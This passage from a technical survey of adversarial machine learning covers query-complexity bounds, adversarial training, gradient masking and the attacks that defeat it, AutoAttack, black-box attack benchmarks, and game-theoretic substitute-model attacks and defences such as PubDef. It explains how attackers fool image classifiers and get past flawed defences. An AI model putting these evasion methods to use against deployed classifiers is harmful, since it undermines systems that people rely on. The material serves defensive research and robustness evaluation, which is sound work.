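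| ZO-VRGDA | Also smooth on average and concave for each sample | Sampled | $\kappa^3 d/\epsilon^3$ |
| Extragradient, both gradients estimated | Convex in $x$, concave in $y$ | Exact | $d\,LD^2/\epsilon$ |
| Extragradient, mixed oracle | Convex in $x$, concave in $y$ | Exact | $d_x LD^2/\epsilon$, plus $LD^2/\epsilon$ exact gradients |

In the last two rows, $\epsilon$ bounds the gap from a saddle point, so their lower powers of $\epsilon$ do not show that these methods are faster on the same task.

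*Gradient-Free Methods with Inexact Oracle for Convex-Concave Stochastic Saddle-Point Problem* (Beznosikov, Sadiev and Gasnikov, 2020) studies losses with bounded gradients that need not be smooth. The method moves both players in one shared random direction, which takes two queries per step. The number of steps grows with the dimension $d$ in general, but only with $\log d$ when the players choose probabilities, as in a matrix game. Pixel perturbations with a separate limit on each pixel are not probabilities, so the $\log d$ result does not apply to them.

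### The bounds of 2026

Several papers in 2026 established how many queries exact-gradient methods need. Zhang, Wu and Yang (2026) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds for Stochastic Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* that a broad class of algorithms needs at least about $\kappa/\epsilon^4$ gradients when the loss is strongly concave in $y$ and samples are random. If the gradients are also smooth on average, the minimum is about $\kappa^{3/2}/\epsilon^3$ for small $\epsilon$. Existing algorithms match both rates. ZO-VRGDA therefore has the best possible power of $\epsilon$ for its setting, but its rate exceeds the exact-gradient minimum by a factor of $\kappa^{3/2} d$.

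Without random samples, the optimal rate with exact gradients is $\sqrt{\kappa}/\epsilon^2$. If function values are exact too, a query method can approximate any such algorithm by replacing each gradient with $d + 1$ queries at a very small width. In principle this takes about $d\sqrt{\kappa}/\epsilon^2$ queries, so ZO-GDMSA's dependence on $\kappa$ is probably not optimal for a query method. With a mixed oracle, the factor $d$ would again shrink to the dimension of the queried variable.

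The problem gets harder if $f$ is only concave in $y$. In *Optimal Deterministic First-Order Oracle Complexity for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, Pan, Zheng and Li (2026) show that the number of queries needed depends on the kind of solution sought. Finding a pair $(x, y)$ that is nearly stationary for each player with the other held fixed takes about $1/\epsilon^{5/2}$ queries. Finding an $x$ that is nearly stationary for the worst-case loss takes about $1/\epsilon^3$, which is ten times as many at $\epsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants. The second kind of solution is the relevant one when the attacker moves after the defender.

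Wu, Gu and Yang (2026) prove in *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* that the second kind takes about $1/\epsilon^6$ with random samples. *Lower Bounds for Stochastic First-Order Algorithms with Variance Reduction* (2026) extends this line of work to algorithms that evaluate the same sample at several points.

These results are less informative about query attackers. The bounds of Wu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues cover algorithms that leave a coordinate at zero until some earlier gradient has been nonzero there. They don't cover forward differences, which change a coordinate to estimate its gradient. The theorem of Pan and colleagues covers every deterministic algorithm that receives the value and both gradients at each point. An algorithm may ignore some of this information, so the theorem also applies to deterministic query methods, including coordinate-wise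 differences and the mixed oracle. But its lower bound of $1/\epsilon^3$ has no dimension factor, so it doesn't measure how many more queries an algorithm needs when gradients are missing. In 2020, Wang and colleagues had named lower bounds for zeroth-order methods as an open direction.

New upper bounds for query methods also appeared. All the rates in the table assume a smooth loss, which networks with ReLU units do not have. Shi and Luo (2026), in *Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, drop that assumption. They accept a pair as nearly stationary if, for each player, some average of the gradients within a distance $r$ is close to zero, with an adjustment at the edges of the allowed sets. Their simplest method needs a number of queries of order

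$$\frac{(d_x+d_y)^3}{r^4\epsilon^6}$$

when the other quantities are fixed, or $(d_x+d_y)^3/(r^4\epsilon^3)$ if the loss is strongly concave in $y$. For 1,000 coordinates in total, the dimension contributes a factor of a billion, compared with a thousand for the smooth methods. The loss must still be concave in $y$, so the theorem does not cover perturbations of a ReLU network's input.

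## Adversarial training: a defender who computes the attacker's gradient

Adversarial training is the usual way to solve the robust-training problem approximately. The defender attacks its own model during training and computes exact gradients for both players, even if it expects real attackers to have only query access.

### The training loop

Mądry and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR10 images, whose colour values run from 0 to 255, against perturbations of up to 8 per value. Each update of the weights takes five steps:

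1. Take a batch of training images and add random noise of up to 8 to every colour value.
2. Run the images through the network with its current weights, and backpropagate the loss to the input.
3. Move every value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss, and pull back any value that is now more than 8 from its original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken seven steps.
5. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, backpropagate it to the weights, and move the weights against that gradient.

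The defender then discards the perturbations, because it computed them for the old weights, and computes new ones for the next batch. Each update takes eight forward and backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training. With forward differences instead of backpropagation, the seven attack steps alone would take 21,511 forward passes per image.

A weaker simulated attack takes less computation but may not produce a robust network. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against the fast gradient sign method with a large $\varepsilon$, the networks overfitted to its narrow range of perturbations and had no resistance to PGD. Training against PGD also needs larger networks. Some small networks that could learn the task under ordinary training predicted the same class for every image when trained against PGD.

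The table shows how the largest CIFAR10 network did after training.

| Attack | Source of the gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

An attacker without the weights who could train a copy the same way did about 14 percentage points worse at seven steps. An attacker with only an ordinarily trained copy achieved almost nothing.

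### Why one simulated attacker can stand in for all of them

Let $\delta_A$ be the perturbation that an attack $A$ produces, by whatever means. If it lies in the allowed set $S$, then

$$L(\theta, x+\delta_A, y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

This inequality holds no matter how the attacker found $\delta_A$. If no perturbation in $S$ changes the label, a query attacker can't find one with any number of queries. A defender who could make the right-hand side small for every input would not need to know whether attackers can see gradients, scores, labels or none of these.

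Similarly, a white-box attacker can carry out every query attack, because they have the weights and can run the model to answer their own queries. The best white-box attack is therefore at least as strong as the best query attack.

The training loop never computes the maximum. It uses PGD, a white-box attack, and the loss PGD reaches is only a lower bound on the maximum, as it is for any attack. Suppose the worst perturbation of an image gives a loss of 5, PGD reaches 1, and a query attack reaches 4. The defender measures a loss of 1 during training, but an attacker who can only query the model can later cause a loss of 4.

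Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave this gap a name. Let $R(\theta)$ be the average loss under the worst perturbations and $\hat R(\theta, A)$ the average loss under attack $A$. The model's obscurity to $A$ is the difference, so

$$\hat R(\theta, A) = R(\theta) - \mathrm{Obscurity}(\theta, A).$$

Training lowers the left-hand side. It can do this by making the worst perturbations less harmful, which is the aim, or by making them harder for $A$ to find. Training on the fast gradient sign method apparently made them harder to find rather than less harmful.

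The case for PGD is therefore empirical. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only input gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does, because PGD's many restarts all ended at similar values. They compared this with cryptography, which protects only against attackers with limited computing power. They expected attackers without gradients to be weaker still, but their black-box tests used substitute models rather than queries. In the preprint's abstract they promised a guarantee against "any adversary", but in the published abstract they narrowed this to "a well-defined class of adversaries", which fits the evidence better.

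### When the gradient is uninformative

Gradient masking, where the input gradient is a poor guide to adversarial examples, can arise from rescaling alone. The two-feature classifier from earlier has weights $(2, -1)$ and gives the input $(1, 1)$ a score of 1. Multiply the weights by 1,000. Every prediction stays the same, and the perturbation $(-0.4, +0.4)$ still flips the label. But the score is now 1,000, and the input gradient of the logistic loss contains the factor

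$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1000}} \approx 10^{-434},$$

which a computer rounds to zero. PGD, started at the original input, has no direction to move in, so the classifier looks robust.

A query attacker who tries the four corners of the allowed set finds the flaw within four queries. One who estimates gradients from very short steps fails just as PGD does, because the loss rounds to zero at both ends of each step. A query attacker's advantage over PGD therefore comes from being able to test points further away. Uesato and colleagues make the same point about gradient-free methods in general, which measure changes over finite distances, while a gradient describes an infinitesimally small region.

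This problem turned out to be widespread. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, whose creators claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on gradients that were useless by design. Their new attacks defeated six of these defences completely and the other partially.

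These were adaptive attacks, meaning that the attacker designed them with knowledge of the defence, and they repaired the gradient in different ways depending on what was wrong with it:

- Some defences process the image with a step $g$ that has no useful derivative, such as rounding colour values to a few levels. Since $g(x)$ is close to $x$, the attacker runs the image through $g$ as usual but treats $g$ as the identity during backpropagation. In effect it uses the classifier's gradient at $g(x)$ as the gradient at $x$.
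- Others change the image or the network at random for each input. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Others run a long optimisation on the input first, which makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker searches over a different variable, chosen so that the optimisation leaves its images unchanged.

Uesato and colleagues tested some of the same defences, using SPSA where exact gradients were missing or useless. SPSA is an older optimisation method that estimates gradients from symmetric differences in random directions. The table compares results for defences that both groups attacked. The groups used different perturbation limits on ImageNet, so the last two columns are only roughly comparable there.

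| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy in earlier tests | Repaired or ordinary gradients | Attacks including SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the image with a generative model | CIFAR10 | 75% | 9% | Below 10% |
| Non-differentiable image transformations | ImageNet | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | 0% | Below 1% |
| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR10 | 47% | 47% | Just below 47% |

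Two different methods almost completely defeated the first three defences but had little effect on adversarial training, which is good evidence that the CIFAR10 network's robustness was mostly real, though only against perturbations of the size it had trained on. The Square Attack did far better than PGD on the digit classifier from the same work, so adversarial training doesn't guarantee informative gradients either.

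A defender also wants informative gradients, because gradients that mislead a real attacker also mislead the simulated one, so the network learns little from further training.

### Why AutoAttack includes a query attack

A white-box attacker can also query the model, so if a query attack beats a white-box attack, the white-box attack is failing. Athalye and colleagues list this as a warning sign of masked gradients. Other signs are a single-step attack that beats an iterative one, random sampling that finds adversarial examples where PGD finds none, and an attack that still fails on some images when perturbations are unlimited.

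Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built this check into a standard test called AutoAttack. They argued that ordinary PGD often overestimates robustness because it uses a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$ and halves them at set checkpoints if too few recent steps have raised the loss. After each halving, it restarts from the best point so far.

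Cross-entropy is the cause of the rescaling problem above. Croce and Hein found a real case, a published CIFAR10 defence whose gradient was zero in almost every coordinate. Dividing its scores by a constant was enough to make PGD work again. For Auto-PGD they designed a loss that ignores scale. Let $z_y$ be the score of the true class and $z_{\pi_1} \ge z_{\pi_2} \ge z_{\pi_3}$ the three highest scores. The difference of logits ratio is

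$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

If the true class scores 10 and the next two score 7 and 4, the ratio is $-(10-7)/(10-4) = -0.5$, and it stays the same if the model multiplies every score by 1,000. It is positive when the model misclassifies the image. Over 43 models, Auto-PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.0% with cross-entropy and to 48.5% with this ratio. Switching from the best version of ordinary PGD to Auto-PGD changed accuracy by at most two points with either loss, so the loss mattered more than the step size.

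AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts as robustly classified only if all of them fail:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the ratio, tried on nine wrong classes.
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- The Square Attack, with 5,000 queries per image.

Only the Square Attack uses no gradients, so it can still succeed when the other three fail. A defence's creators don't have to tune any of the four attacks, which removes a common source of weak tests. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

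They recommended it as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. A defence with unusual features still needs an adaptive attack. The test remains a common benchmark. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it to measure the robustness of image models.

On a network whose gradients are informative, a query attack should do slightly worse than PGD and take far more computation. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports an example, in which an adversarially trained network had 61.1% accuracy under PGD and 64.9% under SPSA. SPSA used 8,192 samples at each of 40 steps, or at least 327,680 queries per image. The two methods reached similar losses on most images, and SPSA rarely did better.

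### How query attacks do against trained networks

Most research on black-box attacks reports results against undefended networks. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, therefore ran 13 such attacks on two ResNet-50 networks, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs, counted any wrong label as success, and limited each change to 4/255 of the colour range.

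Nine of the attacks rely only on a substitute model. The Square Attack and SignFlip, which uses only predicted labels, rely only on queries, at most 1,000 per image. The remaining two use both. TREMBA learns from substitutes which perturbations tend to work, then uses about 4,000 queries to search among them. BASES attacks a weighted group of substitutes and uses about 20 queries to adjust the weights.

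TREMBA succeeded on 89.6% of images against the ordinary network and 3.6% against the adversarially trained one. For BASES, the rates were 81.1% and 2.8%. The table shows success rates against three adversarially trained networks, including Swin-L, a much larger model with more elaborate training.

| Target | AutoAttack | Square Attack | SignFlip | TREMBA | BASES | BASES with robust substitutes |
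|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 20.6% | 4.6% | 4.1% | 2.4% | 12.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 16.1% | 4.3% | 3.6% | 2.8% | – |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 12.6% |

These results fit the bounding argument. Networks trained against a gradient attacker resisted every query attack better than they resisted AutoAttack, and those that resisted AutoAttack better generally resisted the query attacks better too. No attack using only ordinary substitute models reached 3% on any of the three networks.

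The defence was less effective when Djilani and colleagues gave BASES adversarially trained substitutes (last column). The attack's success rate on Swin-L rose tenfold, to almost half that of AutoAttack. Published defences can thus help attackers, who can download them and compute their gradients. However, one of the substitutes came from the same research group as Swin-L and had the same type of architecture, so an attacker who knows less about the target might gain less. Robust substitutes also lowered the success rate of attacks on the ordinary network by 35 percentage points on average, so the attacker has to guess how the target was trained.

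An ensemble of a robust network and an ordinary one did not follow the pattern. It had the lowest AutoAttack success rate of the nine defended models, at 25.5%, but BASES with ordinary substitutes succeeded on 4.8% of images, nearly four times its rate on Swin-L. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the ordinary half of the ensemble makes it vulnerable to attacks computed on ordinary models. AutoAttack results are therefore a good guide to how well a defence resists weaker attackers, but they don't always rank two defences correctly.

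The query limits may also make the defences look stronger than they are. The Square Attack was limited to 1,000 queries here, compared with 5,000 in AutoAttack. Quadrupling the query budgets of TREMBA and BASES made little difference, with TREMBA's success rate rising to 5.2%, but the Square Attack was not given a similar test at this perturbation limit. When the perturbation limit was four times larger, at 16/255, TREMBA succeeded on 32.7% of images against the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

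BlackboxBench seems at first to contradict these findings. Zheng and colleagues also attacked two adversarially trained ResNets on ImageNet, and the best score-based attack, MCG, lost only 10% to 15% of its success rate compared with an ordinary ResNet-50. Two label-only attacks, SignFlip and RayS, succeeded more than 70% of the time. These were targeted attacks, which should be harder than untargeted ones.

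The difference probably comes from the test conditions. Zheng and colleagues allowed up to 100,000 queries per image, a hundred times the Square Attack's limit in RobustBlack. They also allowed changes of 0.03, or 7.65/255. One of their two networks had trained against changes of only 1/255, almost eight times smaller, so the bounding argument does not apply to it.

In BlackboxBench, adversarial training lowered the success rates of most attacks, but the number of queries stayed close to that for an undefended network. One would expect this if training removes many adversarial examples and leaves the rest about as easy to find. Adding random noise to the inputs raised the number of queries but lowered success rates only slightly.

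### Which attacker should a defender assume?

The argument for assuming white-box access comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Likewise, a classifier's robustness should not depend on keeping its design or weights secret. Weights can get out through theft, an employee, software that runs on customers' devices, or the extraction attacks described earlier. In March 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA language models appeared online about a week after the company began giving them to selected researchers.

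A network's weights are a poor substitute for the secret key that Kerckhoffs allowed. An owner can easily replace a key, and the new key makes the old one worthless. Retraining a network takes a lot of computation, and the old weights stay useful to the attacker as a separately trained copy of the new network. In the CIFAR10 results above, an attacker with such a copy still reduced accuracy from 87.3% to 64.2%.

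The main argument against is the cost to everyone who isn't an attacker. The CIFAR10 architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Suppose a share $q$ of inputs comes from white-box attackers who always fool the ordinary network and leave the trained one with 45.8% accuracy. The two networks make equally many mistakes when

$$95.2\,(1-q) = 87.3\,(1-q) + 45.8\,q,$$

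which gives $q \approx 0.15$. With fewer attacks than that, adversarial training causes more mistakes than it prevents. If a successful attack does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to about one input in 580. The choice therefore depends heavily on the application, and a photo-sorting service and a malware filter could reasonably choose differently.

Djilani and colleagues argue that large models and extensive data augmentation have eliminated this loss of clean accuracy. The loss seems to have shrunk but not disappeared, judging by the ImageNet results that Zheng and colleagues list. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 64.0%, compared with 76.2% for the ordinary one, a loss of 12 points. The newer architectures Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B lost 9 and 8 points.

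The other objection is that white-box attackers may not exist in practice. Apruzzese and colleagues, from industry and academia, summarise this as "Real attackers don't compute gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they could not identify anyone who had used gradients to craft a real-world attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the objection to network intrusion detection systems, whose gradients outsiders cannot access and which they usually cannot query either. The paper reports an argument that the most practical attacks are blind changes, made without any knowledge of the model, and concludes that most defences against gradient attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit in this field.

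The bounding argument answers part of this. The inequality still applies to an attacker who doesn't compute gradients, so a defender can prepare for that attacker by simulating one who does. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) takes a similar view. Its attack uses gradients to select promising changes, then runs the model to find the best of them. The paper assumes that an attacker without gradients would do the same search but pick the candidates at random. On that assumption, gradients make the attack more efficient but don't change what it can achieve.

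But that answer covers only attackers who stay within $S$, and the objection is strongest for those who don't. An intruder can change some features of a network connection a great deal and others not at all, rather than adding a small number to each, and the features depend on one another. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) likewise doubts that the standard set-up, with small changes to test images, describes the threats to deployed systems, and notes that attackers have methods besides adversarial examples. If real attackers make changes outside $S$, robust accuracy within $S$ is weak evidence of how well the model resists them, whether or not they have gradients. The defender would do better to correct $S$ first and then use gradients to search it, where the new set allows that.

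A defender who is confident the weights will stay secret can also try to keep more clean accuracy by preparing for a weaker attacker. It can alter the scores it returns to mislead query attacks, or, as PubDef does, train only on attacks computed from public substitute models. If the weights leak, such a defender gets no protection from the bounding argument, because it never tried to lower the maximum over $S$.

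## Games over substitute models, when the attacker cannot search by querying

An attacker who cannot query or inspect the target depends on how well its substitute model represents the target. A defender who expects such attacks has to guess which substitute the attacker will use. Either side can formulate its guess as a game and simulate both players on its own computer.

### Attacking a whole family of classifiers

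Bose and colleagues take the attacker's side. Their no-query attacker knows only a family $\mathcal{F}$ that contains the target, such as all networks of one architecture. Its generator $g$ is a network that takes an image $x$, its label $y$ and some random noise $z$, and returns an altered image within the allowed distance. The objective is

$$\max_{g}\;\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(g(x,y,z)),\,y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[\ell(f(x),\,y)\big],$$

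where $\ell$ is the loss and the second average runs over unaltered images.

Suppose the attacker solves this exactly and the result is $V$. The generator was the best choice against whichever $f$ resists it most, so every classifier in the family satisfies

$$\text{loss on attacked images} \;\ge\; V - \lambda \times \text{loss on ordinary images}.$$

With $V = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, a target whose ordinary loss is 0.2 has a loss of at least 1.8 under attack. The attacker can know this without querying the target, and the inequality holds whether or not the game has a saddle point.

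The second term matters because real targets have to work on ordinary images. With $\lambda = 0$, the attacker would prepare for classifiers that have adapted to its attacks but may be useless for anything else. Bose and colleagues found that the strongest attacks required a positive $\lambda$.

In the formula, the classifier responds to the generator, but a deployed target has already finished training and does not respond. The formula is deliberately pessimistic because the attacker doesn't know which member of the family it faces and so prepares for the most resistant one.

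### When min and max can change places

Proposition 1 of Bose and colleagues gives conditions under which the order of the min and max makes no difference. The loss must be convex in the classifier's output, as cross-entropy is, and the distance that limits the perturbation must also be convex. The generator must be able to represent any perturbation rule that stays within the limit, including randomized rules. The family $\mathcal{F}$ must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two classifiers in it is also in it.

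The proof replaces the generator with the distribution of adversarial examples it produces. A generator can use the noise $z$ to choose at random between two attacks, so any mixture of two achievable distributions is also achievable. The expected loss is linear in the distribution and convex in the classifier. With these properties, a minimax theorem by Ky Fan allows the minimum and maximum to be exchanged. The game therefore has a saddle point, which a training algorithm can try to find.

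Linear classifiers with fixed features form a convex family, as does the set of all functions, but networks of a fixed architecture do not. For example, a network with a single ReLU unit can compute either $\max(x, 0)$ or $\max(-x, 0)$, but their average, $|x|/2$, takes two units. Bose and colleagues argue that large networks come close to convexity because they can approximate almost any function. However, they prove nothing for networks and leave open whether gradient training would find an equilibrium if one existed.

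### An equilibrium for logistic regression

For linear classifiers with logistic loss, Proposition 2 gives the saddle point explicitly. The classifier's weights $w^*$ minimise the worst-case loss from the first section, and the generator is

$$g^*(x, y) = x - y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w^*).$$

It moves every example of one class by the same amount in one direction, and every example of the other class by the same amount in the opposite direction, without using any noise.

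Suppose the input is a single number, 1 or −1, that matches the label three times out of four. Ordinary training gives a weight of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ and an average loss of 0.562. If the attacker may move each input by 0.2, the equilibrium weight is about 0.75. At equilibrium, the attacker moves examples labelled +1 down and those labelled −1 up by 0.2, and the loss is 0.638. No other weight gives a lower loss on the shifted data, where the ordinarily trained classifier has a loss of 0.649.

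The proposition requires that no entry of $w^*$ be zero. In this example, inputs labelled +1 average 0.5, so a shift of 0.5 brings the two class averages together, and the best linear classifier has weight zero and guesses at random. If the limit were larger, an attacker who used all of it would move the averages past each other, and a classifier with a negative weight could exploit this. The attacker should stop at 0.5, but it cannot learn this from the formula for $g^*$.

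In the same example, the attack can help a target outside the assumed family. After the shift of 0.2, examples labelled +1 are at 0.8 and −1.2, and those labelled −1 are at −0.8 and 1.2. No classifier can exceed 75% accuracy on the original data, but a flexible one trained on the shifted data could classify every example correctly, because each of the four positions now reveals the label. Against the family of all possible classifiers, the attacker can do no better here than leave the data unchanged, which guarantees a loss of 0.562.

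Bose and colleagues prove in general that enlarging the family of models can never increase the loss the attacker can guarantee. A narrow family therefore gives a stronger guarantee, but it holds only if the target belongs to that family.

### How the generator did in tests

Bose and colleagues trained the generator and classifier together with a variant of the extragradient method, updating the generator up to 20 times on each batch. They compared it with four attacks that follow the gradients of a single substitute. The strongest of these was usually DI-Attack, which randomly resizes and pads the image at each step so that the result depends less on details specific to the substitute.

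In one test, the attacker knew the target's architecture but had different training images. The generator fooled CIFAR10 targets 87.0% of the time, compared with 84.0% for DI-Attack, and both methods scored 89.5% on MNIST.

Another gave the attacker the training data but not the architecture. The table shows the targets' error rates on CIFAR10, averaged over five architectures, including the substitute's.

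| Substitute | DI-Attack | Generator | Reported relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.9% | 90.5% | 9.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 68.2% | 92.4% | 36.2% |
| VGG-16 | 62.7% | 92.5% | 44.0% |

The average of the last column is the 29.9% improvement in the paper's abstract. However, the VGG-16 error rates imply a gain of about 47%, which would make the average 31%. DI-Attack did much worse with some substitutes than with others, while the generator stayed above 90% with all three, so most of the improvement comes from the generator being less sensitive to the choice of substitute.

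Other attacks sometimes beat the generator. With a Wide ResNet as the substitute, the original version fooled VGG-16 targets 40.8% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the best competing attack. A revised version reached 86.2%. When the attacker knew both the architecture and the full training set, three simpler attacks did better than the generator on CIFAR10, with error rates of at least 99.8% compared with its 98.5%.

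The abstract's other figure, 47.2%, is the average of the relative gains on adversarially trained MNIST (54.1%) and CIFAR10 (40.3%) targets. Relative gains make some small effects look large. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, the generator raised the error rate to 5.9%, compared with 3.1% for the best rival. That is a relative gain of 90%, but the network still classified 94% of the images correctly. On their CIFAR10 network, the error rate was 21.6%, compared with 17.2% for the best rival and 12.9% without any attack.

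The generator was more effective against networks defended by ensemble adversarial training, which trains them on adversarial examples computed on other networks. Four such CIFAR10 networks had error rates between 41% and 52% under the generator's attack, compared with 29% to 42% under the best rival attack.

Bose and colleagues also ran query attacks against the substitute, with ten times their usual query budgets, and sent the results to the target once. On CIFAR10, the Square Attack's images produced an error rate of 21.9%, compared with 97.5% for images from Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Random search can fool the model it queries, but in this test its perturbations transferred to other models far less often than those found with gradients.

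### What a substitute has to share with its target

Bose and colleagues mostly define the family by its architecture, but their results suggest that architecture matters less than training. Their attacks transferred well between architectures but poorly to networks with PGD training. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) holds the architecture fixed by comparing two ResNet-50 networks, one ordinary and one robust. PGD examples computed on the ordinary network fooled the robust one 0.4% of the time, while those computed on the robust network fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time. By contrast, *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarially trained substitutes are highly effective against other adversarially trained networks.

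Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) ran nine attacks across 181 models in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. On CIFAR10, attacks built on ordinary substitutes caused an average error rate of 77.4% on ordinary targets, while those built on robust substitutes caused at most 28.2%. On defended targets the order reversed, with 14.8% for ordinary substitutes and up to 21.3% for robust ones. The defended targets misclassified 12.3% of images even without an attack.

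The attacker thus wants to match the defender's choice of model, and the defender wants to avoid a match. Neither sees the other's model, so Fenaux and colleagues treat the two choices as simultaneous. The table gives the target's error rate on ImageNet under VNI-FGSM, one of the stronger attacks.

| Attacker's substitute | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16% | 30.01% |
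| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender always deploys the defended model, the attacker uses a defended substitute and gets 36.41%. The defender can do slightly better by deploying the ordinary model with probability $q$, chosen so that the attacker's two options are equally good:

$$58.16\,q + 30.01\,(1-q) = 34.84\,q + 36.41\,(1-q).$$

This gives $q \approx 0.215$ and an error rate of 36.07%. The attacker's matching strategy is to use an ordinary substitute about 5% of the time. Announcing whether the model is defended would raise the error rate by 0.34 percentage points, because the defender would have to settle on one of the two options.

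The largest such loss across 18 combinations of attack and dataset was 1.04 points, and seven combinations showed no loss. Keeping the defence secret therefore helps the defender little in this game. The choice of substitute matters more to the attacker, who would lose 6.4 points by using an ordinary one against a defended target.

### A defence against attacks on public models

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) approaches the same problem from the defender's side. It assumes an attacker who can download any public model for the task and compute its gradients, but cannot train a model or search by querying the target. This attacker is weaker than the one Bose and colleagues study. On their project page, Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker is also weaker than those usually assumed, but argue that such attacks need the fewest resources and so are likely to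 be the most common. The defender would have to stop other attacks by keeping the weights secret and detecting repeated queries.

An attack is then a pair, one public model and one algorithm for attacking it. If attack $i$ turns $x$ into $x_i$ and has weight $\pi_i$, the defender trains its own weights $\theta$ by solving

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i \pi_i\, L(\theta, x_i, y)\Big].$$

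These attacks follow the gradients of a public model whose weights never change, so unlike the perturbations in ordinary adversarial training, they do not depend on $\theta$. The defender can therefore compute all the altered images $x_i$ before training and reuse them. With fixed $\pi_i$, the min-max problem becomes ordinary training on a larger dataset.

Preparing the attacks once and storing them saves computation. If one unit is the computation needed for one pass over the data with ordinary adversarial training, preparing the attacks takes 16 units, because the defender uses four public models and makes four versions of each attack with ten PGD steps each. Each training pass then takes only 0.2 units. Fifty passes take 26 units in total, including preparation, compared with 50 for adversarial training. Training a second model on the same stored images takes another 10.

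### One model instead of four

To motivate this design, Sitawarin and colleagues first analysed a smaller game. They attacked each of four public models with PGD, then trained four defended models, one against each resulting attack. The attacker picks a public model, the defender picks a defended one, and the payoff is the resulting accuracy. Each defended model is accurate against the attack it was trained on and less accurate against the others.

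With only these options, the defender should choose at random. Suppose for illustration that each model had 96% accuracy against its own attack and 65.3% against each of the other three. A defender who always used the same model would get 65.3%, because the attacker would choose one of the attacks it had not trained on. A defender who drew one of the four at random for each input would get

$$\tfrac14 \times 96 + \tfrac34 \times 65.3 \approx 73\%$$

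whatever the attacker did. In the real matrix the entries are less regular, but linear programming gives the best probabilities, and the accuracy at the equilibrium is 73.0%.

A single model trained on an equal mixture of the four attacks did much better. Its accuracies against them were 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0%, so even an attacker who knew all four numbers could not push it below 90.4%. In the small game the defender could only choose between specialists, but one network can learn to resist all four attacks.

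The larger game, in which the defender may choose any weights, has no known efficient solution, so Sitawarin and colleagues tried several rules for setting the $\pi_i$. The simplest draws one attack at random for each training step. Top-1 always trains on the attack with the highest current loss, which makes training a true min-max problem over a finite list of attacks. DynamicLoss weights each attack in proportion to its recent average loss, much as the ensemble attack shifts weight to the classifiers that are hardest to fool.

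The strict min-max rule, Top-1, brought no clear benefit. On CIFAR10, Top-1 reached 87.0% accuracy under the strongest attack and random draws reached 88.6%. On ImageNet, Top-1 was the worst of the six rules tested, at 57.3%.

### The test with 264 attacks

Sitawarin and colleagues collected 24 models for each of three datasets. Half of the models had ordinary training and half had some form of robust training. They attacked each model with 11 algorithms, which makes 264 attacks per dataset. The "attacked" columns show accuracy under the most successful of these attacks. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

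| Defence | CIFAR10 clean | CIFAR10 attacked | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 attacked | ImageNet clean | ImageNet attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

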